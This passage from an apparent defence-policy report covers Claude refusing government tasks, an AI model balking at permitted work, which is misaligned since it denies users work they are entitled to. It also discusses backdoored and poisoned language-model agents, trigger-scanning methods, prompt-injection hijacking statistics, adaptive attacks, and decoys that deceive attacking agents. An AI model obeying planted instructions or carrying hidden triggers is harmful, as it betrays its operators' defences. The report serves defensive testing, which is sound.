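| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 4 billion | 92.7 per cent | 10.5 per cent |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on ordinary benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

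These models were trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents. But the trigger still sometimes worked on the largest model when poison made up only one part in 200,000 of the training data, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. The attack's success rate rose with model size in every comparison. Three small models are weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger, but these results don't suggest that size offers protection.

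*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during earlier fine-tuning. Hu's agents kept their backdoors after the same kind of training. One likely reason for the difference is that the preference training taught models to refuse harmful requests. That directly opposed the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*, but had little to do with how an agent reacts to a file path.

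Researchers have tested backdoors in somewhat larger models by adding them after the models were trained. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports on agents with up to 20 billion parameters that leaked data when a user's question contained certain words. The triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time in every configuration, and the agents' scores on an ordinary benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent.

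### The Pentagon's data rules

The US Department of Defense (DoD) issued Manual 5000.101 in 2024 for operational tests of AI. The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and adjust how it learns with the validation set, which comes from the same population. After training, developers and testers use a shared test set to judge the model on the same cases. Testers keep the independent test set to themselves. It must share no items with the other sets and must represent real operations, and it can include misleading or faulty inputs. The 200 staged intrusions would qualify as an independent test set only if the developer had never seen them.

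Test plans must include data cards, which explain where a dataset came from, how it was collected and labelled, and what it is for. Testers should also have access to the training data. Under the manual, they should help write contracts that secure the trained parameters, the training methods and access to the developer's computing environment.

These rules work well for a contractor who trains a model to recognise tanks in photographs that the Army supplied. The manual excludes generative AI, but a defence ministry could write the same terms into a contract for a commercial language model. What it could then obtain would depend on how it got the model:

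| What the manual provides for | Model rented through a company's service | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| An independent test set | Yes, but the company may see the questions | Yes, in private |
| No overlap between that set and the training data | Hard to prove without the data | Hard to prove without the data |
| Access to training data | Only if the company agrees | Only if the publisher released it |
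| Trained parameters | Only if the company supplies a copy | Yes |
| A data card | As detailed as the company makes it | As detailed as the publisher makes it |

Testers can get round the overlap problem by writing new intrusions after the model's training has ended.

They can't solve the problem of scale so easily, even with full access to the data. If ordinary documents are about as long as Souly's poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens is about 155 million documents. A team that read 100,000 of them at random would have this chance of seeing even one of the 250:

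1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^100,000, or about 15 per cent.

Hu's poisoned texts read like ordinary technical documents. Software could search the whole collection for gibberish, but to filter out these texts, its developers would need to know what to look for.

Ministries also have limited bargaining power. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the government can obtain data rights when it has funded development. It usually hasn't funded commercial models, and presidential orders since 2025 have directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. GAO also found that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on data rights and testing. A negotiator who wins access to a company's training data may therefore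 have no regular way to share the contract terms with later negotiators.

### What signatures and records prove

A developer can sign a model's weights by computing a hash of the file and using a secret key to create a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This protects an army from someone who swaps the file on a download site, but not from anything that happened before the signing or from someone who has stolen the key. It also doesn't help an army that rents access to a model, because the army never receives the file.

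A bill of materials for a model lists its components, such as the earlier model it builds on, the fine-tuning datasets and the software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, a ministry with these lists can quickly identify the products built on it. But the supplier writes the list and can leave something out, even if the list is signed, because a signature proves only who wrote it.

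A dataset record lists each document's source, collection date and fingerprint, along with any filtering. It can reveal tampering between collection and training. In the planted web pages example, the developer collected exactly what the intelligence service had published, so the fingerprints would match and wouldn't reveal the planted content. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends that governments assure the "custody, provenance, and quality" of training data, but it doesn't specify how.

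Attested training connects the dataset record to the finished weights. Specialised hardware signs a statement that a particular program trained on a particular dataset and produced weights with a particular fingerprint. Without it, a buyer has to take the developer's word that the recorded data and the delivered model belong together. The buyer still has to trust the hardware's maker, and the proof has to cover all of the many chips used to train a large model. Repeating the training and comparing fingerprints is not a good substitute, because the same data can produce different models in different runs, as the DoD manual warns. The attestation would still be valid if the dataset contained the planted pages and the model had a backdoor as a result.

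### Searching a model for triggers

Testers have to examine a model itself to find out whether it is harmless. They can search for a trigger without knowing what it is, but the published methods have modest success rates, and researchers have tested them mostly on small models.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It extracts text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent.

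If a ministry initially put the chance of a backdoor at one in 100, a scan that found nothing would reduce it to about one in 800. This estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the trial, in which a fixed trigger produced a fixed output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a different kind, which responded to a topic. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model related to the hidden behaviour, so a scanner that relies on the model leaking such behaviour in its output would have had little evidence to use.

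Another method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and watches for sudden changes in behaviour. It needs only the model's outputs, so testers could in principle use it on a rented model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports 23 triggers in 1,067 rounds on backdoored models, or 2.16 per cent, and two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean ones. If each round had the same independent chance of success, testers would need n rounds for a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger, where

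(1 − 0.0216)^n = 0.05, so n is about 137.

A search of that length on a clean model would raise a false alarm about 21 per cent of the time. Testers can check each alarm by running the suspected trigger again, with and without its surrounding text. The larger problem is that nobody knows how well the success rate carries over to a trigger chosen by an intelligence service. The rate varied even among the small models in the study, and was 7 per cent for one of them.

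### An open-weight model from a rival state

Cyber Command's infrastructure is meant to allow the use of open-source Chinese models. If the Army ran the base's agent on one, the publisher's signature would prove that the file came from the company the Army has doubts about. The Army would probably not get the training data, but it would hold the weights, so it could scan them and test the model in private. It can't do either with a rented American model.

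A hostile publisher would probably choose a trigger that outside researchers were unlikely to find, such as the name of a military unit. Hu's results make this a realistic concern. On the largest model, the naturally occurring file path worked about nine times as often as the rare string, even with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. Testers should run the same intrusions twice, once with the base's real machine names, unit names and file paths, and once with invented ones. If the agent does clearly worse with the real names, they have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

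The harness can limit some of the damage. Its permission check would stop a backdoored model from isolating a server without approval, and a network with no internet connection would stop the model from downloading an attacker's program. Neither control would help if the trigger made the agent ignore an intruder, because both only block actions. The Army could have another supplier's model read the same alerts. This would protect well against a backdoor built in by one developer, but less well against poisoned web pages, which both developers may have collected.

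The risk therefore depends on how the model is used. A rival state's model would be a poor choice as the base's only defender, but it could usefully join other tools in looking for flaws in the Army's own software, because any real flaw it found would be worth knowing about and the other tools might catch the ones it concealed.

### A model fine-tuned by a contractor

The Army might trust the model's developer but hire a contractor to fine-tune the model on the base's logs. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary might infiltrate those contractors, though there has been less research on how practical this would be.

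An attacker may need to poison very little training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes models fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2 per cent) made the trigger work more than 90 per cent of the time. A small team could still read all 24,500 examples, but a pretraining set is too large for anyone to read.

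The Army can also compare the weights from before and after the contractor's work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test for unusual patterns in the changes. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both trained more slowly than the clean models used to set the threshold. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. Six clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent. The test also needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison, so the contract should require the contractor to supply the original weights, the data and the training settings, which would let the Army make its own.

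A model can be dangerous even when the developer's signature and the contractor's data are both in order. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research from the same year in which fine-tuning itself activated a backdoor. The original model would pass the Army's tests, and the backdoor would become active when the contractor, acting in good faith, trained the model on clean logs. Testers therefore have to examine the final weights and re-examine them after every later round of training.

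### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also reject a model because it distrusts the supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, after the company insisted on contractual limits on government use of its models. Anthropic was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. A designation lets the government bar its contractors from using the company's products.

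The two laws led to two lawsuits with opposite results. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

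By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited problems with Claude refusing government tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost under ABC News' headline.

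The dispute was about the department's fear that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into Claude, not about where Claude came from or whether an outsider had altered it. Testers could have examined part of that fear by running a frozen copy on the tasks the contract allowed, counting the refusals, and repeating the test for each update. They could not have predicted what Anthropic would put in a future update or whether it would keep supplying the model. A buyer can reasonably judge a vendor on those questions, but that judgement is not evidence about a particular set of weights. The court's point about training and updates would also apply to any company that trains and maintains its own model, including whichever one replaces Anthropic.

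Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the existing ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

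## Manipulation by an adversary

Manipulation means changing a system's behavior during use by altering its inputs or operating environment. An adversary who controls what a model reads can direct its behavior even if no one has tampered with its training data or weights. Unlike data poisoning, manipulation doesn't change the weights, so inspecting them before deployment can't reveal it.

### Four kinds of manipulation

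In prompt injection, the adversary plants text that the system takes for an instruction. Testers call the result agent hijacking if an agent then carries out the adversary's task. Evasion means making hostile activity look ordinary so that the system doesn't react. Extraction means getting the system to reveal something secret, such as a password. In deception through a false environment, the adversary builds fake servers, files or accounts so that the system draws the wrong conclusion.

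| Kind | Against the agent defending the base | Against the fuel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in a log leads it to close an alert | Text on a server sends it after a different target |
| Evasion | An intruder works in office hours with the administrators' own tools | Monitoring software passes for an ordinary program |
| Extraction | A fake login page collects its password | A fake service collects the key it uses to reach its model |
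| False environment | Faked signs of an intrusion make it isolate a healthy laptop | A decoy server absorbs the whole attack |

An adversary can combine these kinds of manipulation. *AgentTrap* (2026) gives the example of a fake web service whose misleading replies get an attacking agent to reveal its own access key, which combines a false environment with extraction. Testers should still measure each kind separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. An agent that never obeys text it finds in a file can still be fooled by a decoy server, because the decoy gives it no orders.

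### Why cyber agents are unusually exposed

Agents built on language models generally receive their developer's instructions and the material they work on as a single input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

The base's agent reads logs, files, web pages and service messages, and an intruder can write to all of them, whereas an office assistant reads mostly honest email. The fuel agent is more exposed still, because the adversary owns the whole network. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes the same problem for agents that test networks for weaknesses. When such an agent connects to a hostile server, the server's reply goes straight into the model. All 14 kinds of attack in that study worked, and such an attack can give the hostile server control of the tester's computers. Those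 agents ran on models that are now old, so the result is better evidence of the exposure than of current failure rates.

Cyber agents also can't follow the usual advice to avoid untrusted content. An email assistant can discard a suspicious message, but the base's agent needs to examine it as evidence. Filtering out everything that resembles an attack would remove much of what the agent needs to read.

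### Building a manipulation test

A manipulation test has five parts. For the base's agent, they might be:

- a legitimate task, such as investigating an alert on a laptop that an intruder controls
- a planted influence, such as text in a log that an intruder could have written
- a harmful outcome, here that the agent closes the alert and leaves the intruder connected
- a success criterion that a program can check, such as "alert closed, laptop still connected, operator not told within ten minutes"
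- repeated attempts, with different texts and several runs of each

Testers also need runs without the planted text, because the agent sometimes makes mistakes without it. Suppose the agent wrongly closes the alert in 3 of 50 ordinary runs and in 11 of 50 runs with the text. The attack then accounts for about 16 percentage points of the 22% error rate, although this estimate is very uncertain because the samples are small. Testers should also record whether the agent did its legitimate job, because an agent could resist any text planted in logs by refusing to read them.

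### CAISI's hijacking experiments

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its experiments on hijacking AI agents in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. Each scenario paired a user's task with a malicious one hidden in the data. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

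The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested these attacks on office tasks they had set aside, which is important because an attack tuned to one task might work only on that task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. An adversary might therefore not need to know the base's network in detail.

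The model is long out of date, but the gap between its results of 11 and 81 per cent is still instructive because only the attackers' effort changed.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. A commander who saw only the average couldn't tell whether the agent's failures were trivial or disastrous.

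### Competitions and current scores

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a government team has. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in third-party material, which are mostly what cyber agents face, worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for those that users typed in directly.

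A later competition focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

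The secrecy requirement makes those rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts met the other criteria. An agent on the base that wrongly isolates a machine causes an outage even if it admits doing so. On the other hand, contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real intruder would usually know less.

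Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on other models, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An adversary without access to the Army's model could therefore develop attacks on a more resistant public model and try them on the Army's. Testers can do the same, which takes less work than developing new attacks for each model.

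The best scores have since improved a good deal. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer benchmark in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A public tracker from Gray Swan, the AI security company that hosted the 2026 competition, provides newer results. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Cyber Command wants to be able to run open Chinese models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1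 Pro. These scores can help the Army choose a model, but they don't measure how often an intruder would hijack the base's agent in its own harness.

### Why one success rate misleads

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time sounds weak. But if each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n, which for p = 0.01 and n = 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

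Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose every attack on a model works in one of 100 scenarios and none works in the other 99. The attacker's average success rate is 1 per cent for a single attempt and still 1 per cent after 100 attempts per scenario. It would be 63 per cent after 100 attempts if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success. A rate of 1 per cent for one attempt is therefore compatible with anything from 1 to 63 per cent for 100 attempts, as long as the attacker learns nothing along the way. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63 per cent.

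Published results for repeated attempts fall between these extremes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
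| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The single-attempt rate badly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, while the formula overstates it, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

Attack success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per attempt or per scenario. In the 2026 competition, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35 per cent. The per-scenario rate is more relevant to a determined attacker who needs only one success, while the per-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who gets a single try.

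The number of attempts an intruder gets depends on the network. An intruder who can write to the base's logs might plant 1,000 messages in a day. If each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 86 per cent. But a single failed attempt could expose the intruder if somebody noticed it. Testers should therefore measure how often the agent reports attempted manipulation, as well as how often the manipulation succeeds, because detecting the third attempt can prevent the other 997.

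### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, usually against other models. It is easy to run and repeat, and it tests every model on the same attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attack after each result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

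A good score on a fixed set is therefore poor evidence that an agent is strong, though a fixed set can show that an agent is weak. This limit applies to the scores for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, that benchmark draws on 1,130 existing attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. If so, the 2.0 per cent measures resistance to a strong collection of known attacks, and a team that spent a month attacking only Opus 5 might do much better.

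The results of adaptive testing depend on the team's skill, so two agencies could test the same agent and get very different numbers. Adaptive testing also has no natural end. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. A commander does care about that effort. If a skilled team needs three months to beat the base's agent and the base changes its defences every month, the weakness may never matter. The test report should therefore state the team's size, time and access.

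### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders can manipulate attacking agents too. In late 2024, researchers built decoys with prompt injections that made an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. Newer decoys present false facts, rather than instructions, for the agent to act on. *AgentSnare* (2026), for instance, describes a fake operating system that grows as the agent explores it.

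Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, protected web applications that had known flaws. Before any attack, an AI model read each application's code, marked weak spots, and planned fake pages and fake passwords. If a visitor opened a fake page, used a fake password or attacked a marked spot, a router treated the visitor as an attacker and sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

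The decoys reduced the number of real applications compromised by an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 to 5. ARTEX, an attack program that spies and criminals were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, compromised 20 of 40 applications without the decoys and none with them, although only 31 of the runs with decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, the decoys reduced the number ARTEX compromised from 15 to none.

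ARTEX's attacks still succeeded against the isolated copy in 14 of the 40 cases and 12 of the 20, and its operator could have mistaken these successes for real break-ins. Across all the protected tests, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so some agents are much harder to fool than others.

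Roh and colleagues did not compare their decoys with blocking the attacker on detection, and their attackers never reset the router by changing identity. A smaller experiment suggests that decoys may matter less than ordinary repairs. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model access to a service that leaked a real key, and the model stole the protected records in all 20 runs. Closing the leak reduced the thefts to zero. Putting a fake key in place of the real one prevented no further thefts, but it identified the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs.

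In another of Ghifiardi's exercises, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. If the Army put decoys on the base's network, its own agent might do the same during an investigation. Testers should run the agent and the decoys together before anyone relies on the decoys' alarms to identify intruders.

Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared agents that differed only in their instructions. Agents with no guidance identified 19 per cent of the decoys, while agents told which signs to look for identified 97 per cent and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7 per cent of the time. Both groups encountered the signs about equally often, but only the second group took them as evidence of deception. These were well-known open-source decoys with documented flaws,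 but an adversary's custom-built copy of a fuel depot would have no such documentation.

### Testing the fuel agent against deception

The fuel agent could report that it had shut down the scheduling server when it had only shut down a decoy copy. The adversary's tanks would keep their fuel, and the commander might send troops forward on the false assumption that the server was down. Testing whether someone could take over the agent would not reveal this danger, because a decoy misleads the agent without taking control of it.

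Testers should therefore put decoys on the range and judge success by the state of the real server, never by the agent's report. They should measure how often the agent wrongly reports success and how much false intelligence it passes on. They should also swap some labels, so that a civilian airline's server looks like the army's. An adversary could swap labels to protect the depot, or to provoke an attack on civilians and publicise it.

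Instructions on recognising decoys might help, but an agent that becomes too suspicious will skip real targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attacking agent that estimates how genuine each machine is and abandons those that look fake, to save computing resources. Testers need to count the genuine machines such an agent abandons as well as the decoys it enters.

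Decoy awareness also makes tests harder to interpret. Owners usually stop a decoy from connecting to the outside world, and Xie and colleagues build that assumption into their agent. A properly sealed test range is also cut off from the outside world, so a fuel agent trained to avoid decoys may classify the whole range as a decoy. It may then give up, or behave more recklessly than it would on a network it classified as real.

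*Say Shibboleth* cites a decoy system that leads an attacking agent to compromise its own operator's machine. The paper also covers ways for defenders to identify the model and harness behind an attack. A range with only passive decoys would test for neither danger, so the people playing the defenders should be allowed to try both.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Most of this research comes from laboratories and public contests. The Pentagon's main public effort to attack AI systems in realistic military conditions is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), run by DARPA, its advanced research agency. DARPA sought proposals in March 2025, and its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) noted then that researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the conditions.

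SABER is meant to create an AI red team that serves as a model, with its own tools and techniques. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the team will assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will combine several winning bidders into one team, which will have to deal with multiple sensors, such as a vehicle's cameras and laser scanner. DARPA will also vary how much the team is told about its targets to see how much inside knowledge helps.

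Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February 2026 that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques and tools (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*).

SABER's test subjects are very different from the base's agent. Its concerns include patterns that fool a camera, which an adversary has to place physically in front of the vehicle. Text in a log is easy to plant and can take any form. But the plan to vary the attackers' knowledge would transfer well. Testers could attack the base's agent first as outsiders, then with a description of its tools, and finally with a full copy. If the success rate jumped at the last stage, the commander would know that much of the agent's protection came from keeping its design secret, and that a single leak could remove that protection.

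### A pass mark when no model is immune

A commander can't require a system to be immune to manipulation before it passes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers beat every model in the 2026 contest, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The best counter-evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The result also applies to Anthropic's browser software rather than a military harness.

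A low numerical limit would be very hard to meet. Suppose the commander accepts a 1 per cent chance that an intruder who plants 1,000 messages will hijack the agent. If the attempts are independent, each can have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a hijacking to show that the agent meets this limit. The 0.2 per cent rate measured for Opus 5 is 200 times the limit.

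The usual reply is that a hijacked model does less damage if the system around it restricts what it can do. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and describes fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send data to. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that separate untrusted material from decisions about what to do. On the base, a model with no tools could read the logs and pass only a machine's name and a verdict to a second model that acts. An intruder's text could still cause a false verdict, but it could not reach the second model as an instruction.

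Testers can check this kind of protection without hijacking the model. They replace it with a script that sends the most harmful commands it can, and see which ones get through. On the base, the permission check would protect the servers. But the agent may isolate laptops and workstations at any hour, so the script could cut off every one of them in minutes. The obvious remedy is to limit the agent to, say, five isolations an hour without the operator's approval. To pass, the system must prevent a listed set of outcomes even if the adversary controls the model completely.

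That limit would slow the response to a real attack, and speed was the reason for using the agent. If an intruder took over 60 laptops at once, the agent could isolate only five before having to wait for a person. As with a backdoor, limiting the agent's actions also doesn't help when it ignores an intruder. The pass mark for missed intruders therefore has to depend partly on the model's own resistance to manipulation, and the scores above are an uncertain measure of that resistance.

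Fixed rules can keep the fuel agent's computer away from its owner's other networks in case a decoy counterattacks, but they can't distinguish a real server from a copy. Human attackers have the same difficulty. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional red teamers in which merely warning them about possible deception slowed them down. A workable pass mark would be for the agent to report false successes no more often than a human team does on the same range with the same decoys. An agent that met this standard could still be fooled, so the commander would also want separate evidence that the fuel deliveries had stopped.

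## Who tests, who decides, and when the evidence expires

A commander who sets a pass mark for the base's agent will usually rely on other people to report whether the agent met it. The commander needs to know what those testers could see, whom they could tell, and what they stood to gain, and needs to know the same about whoever decides whether to field the agent. Army Cyber Command builds, approves and uses its own agents, and public accounts of the process mention no outside tester.

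### What makes a tester independent

Independent testers need access to every version of the system and to its logs. The agent's nine breaches on the night shift showed up only in the logs. Testers also need freedom to publish what they find, or to report it to someone senior to the people responsible for the agent. Their income, promotion and next contract shouldn't depend on the result.

Few testers have all of this. A university team might have no stake in a weapon but lack the clearance to read its logs. The developer can read everything but wants to sell the weapon.

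| Who tests | Access | Freedom to report | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Chooses what to publish | Large, since a bad result can delay sales |
| A contractor hired by the developer | Whatever the contract grants | Often needs the client's consent | Wants the next contract |
| A government institute | Whatever developers agree to, while testing is voluntary | Can report to ministers, and publishes some results | Sells nothing, but needs developers to keep cooperating |
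| A military test office | Good for systems the government owns, poor for rented models | Reports to senior officials and sometimes to the legislature | Sells nothing, but its own department wants the system |

Developers sometimes report results that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it placed its model at the Critical level. But outsiders can't tell how often a company drops a test that makes it look bad.

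Contractors add expertise, but the client often controls what becomes public. For example, CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers when it checked OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face break-in. METR publishes its reviews but can lack access, as when it judged part of Anthropic's risk report using only the report itself.

AISI probably comes closest to independence among the public testers. It can test models without the developers' classifiers, and it has published an account of its own July incident. But a company that disliked AISI's findings could refuse to cooperate next time.

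### Government tests of commercial models

In the United States, CAISI does most government testing of commercial models. By May 2026 it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also allow classified testing. This matters to military buyers because testers could use attack methods and copies of foreign networks that the government would not show to a company.

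An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a further set of tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. The White House completed the framework for these tests by its deadline, according to an official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can decline to take part. Voluntary testing usually favours those who expect to do well, but it's unclear what counts as doing well here, because a high hacking score alerts the government to a risk and also makes the model more attractive to some customers.

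In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor that the company chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest as any other contractor, unless the terms of the job protected its access and right to publish.

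An Army buyer would learn from the August tests roughly how dangerous a model could be, but not whether it stays within its scope, because the tests measure offensive capability. The tests also can't cover a harness that the Army has yet to build. Outsiders would learn less. CAISI published its method and figures for the hijacking experiments, but few of its 40 evaluations appear to have a public report. Neither the August framework's methods nor any results from it appear to have been published by early December.

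Congress had not required such testing by then either. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators had yet to release the final text of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee has a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and another on updating policy for autonomous systems. The Senate's version would permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The title of the House framework suggests that its priority is speed, though it could still include tests.

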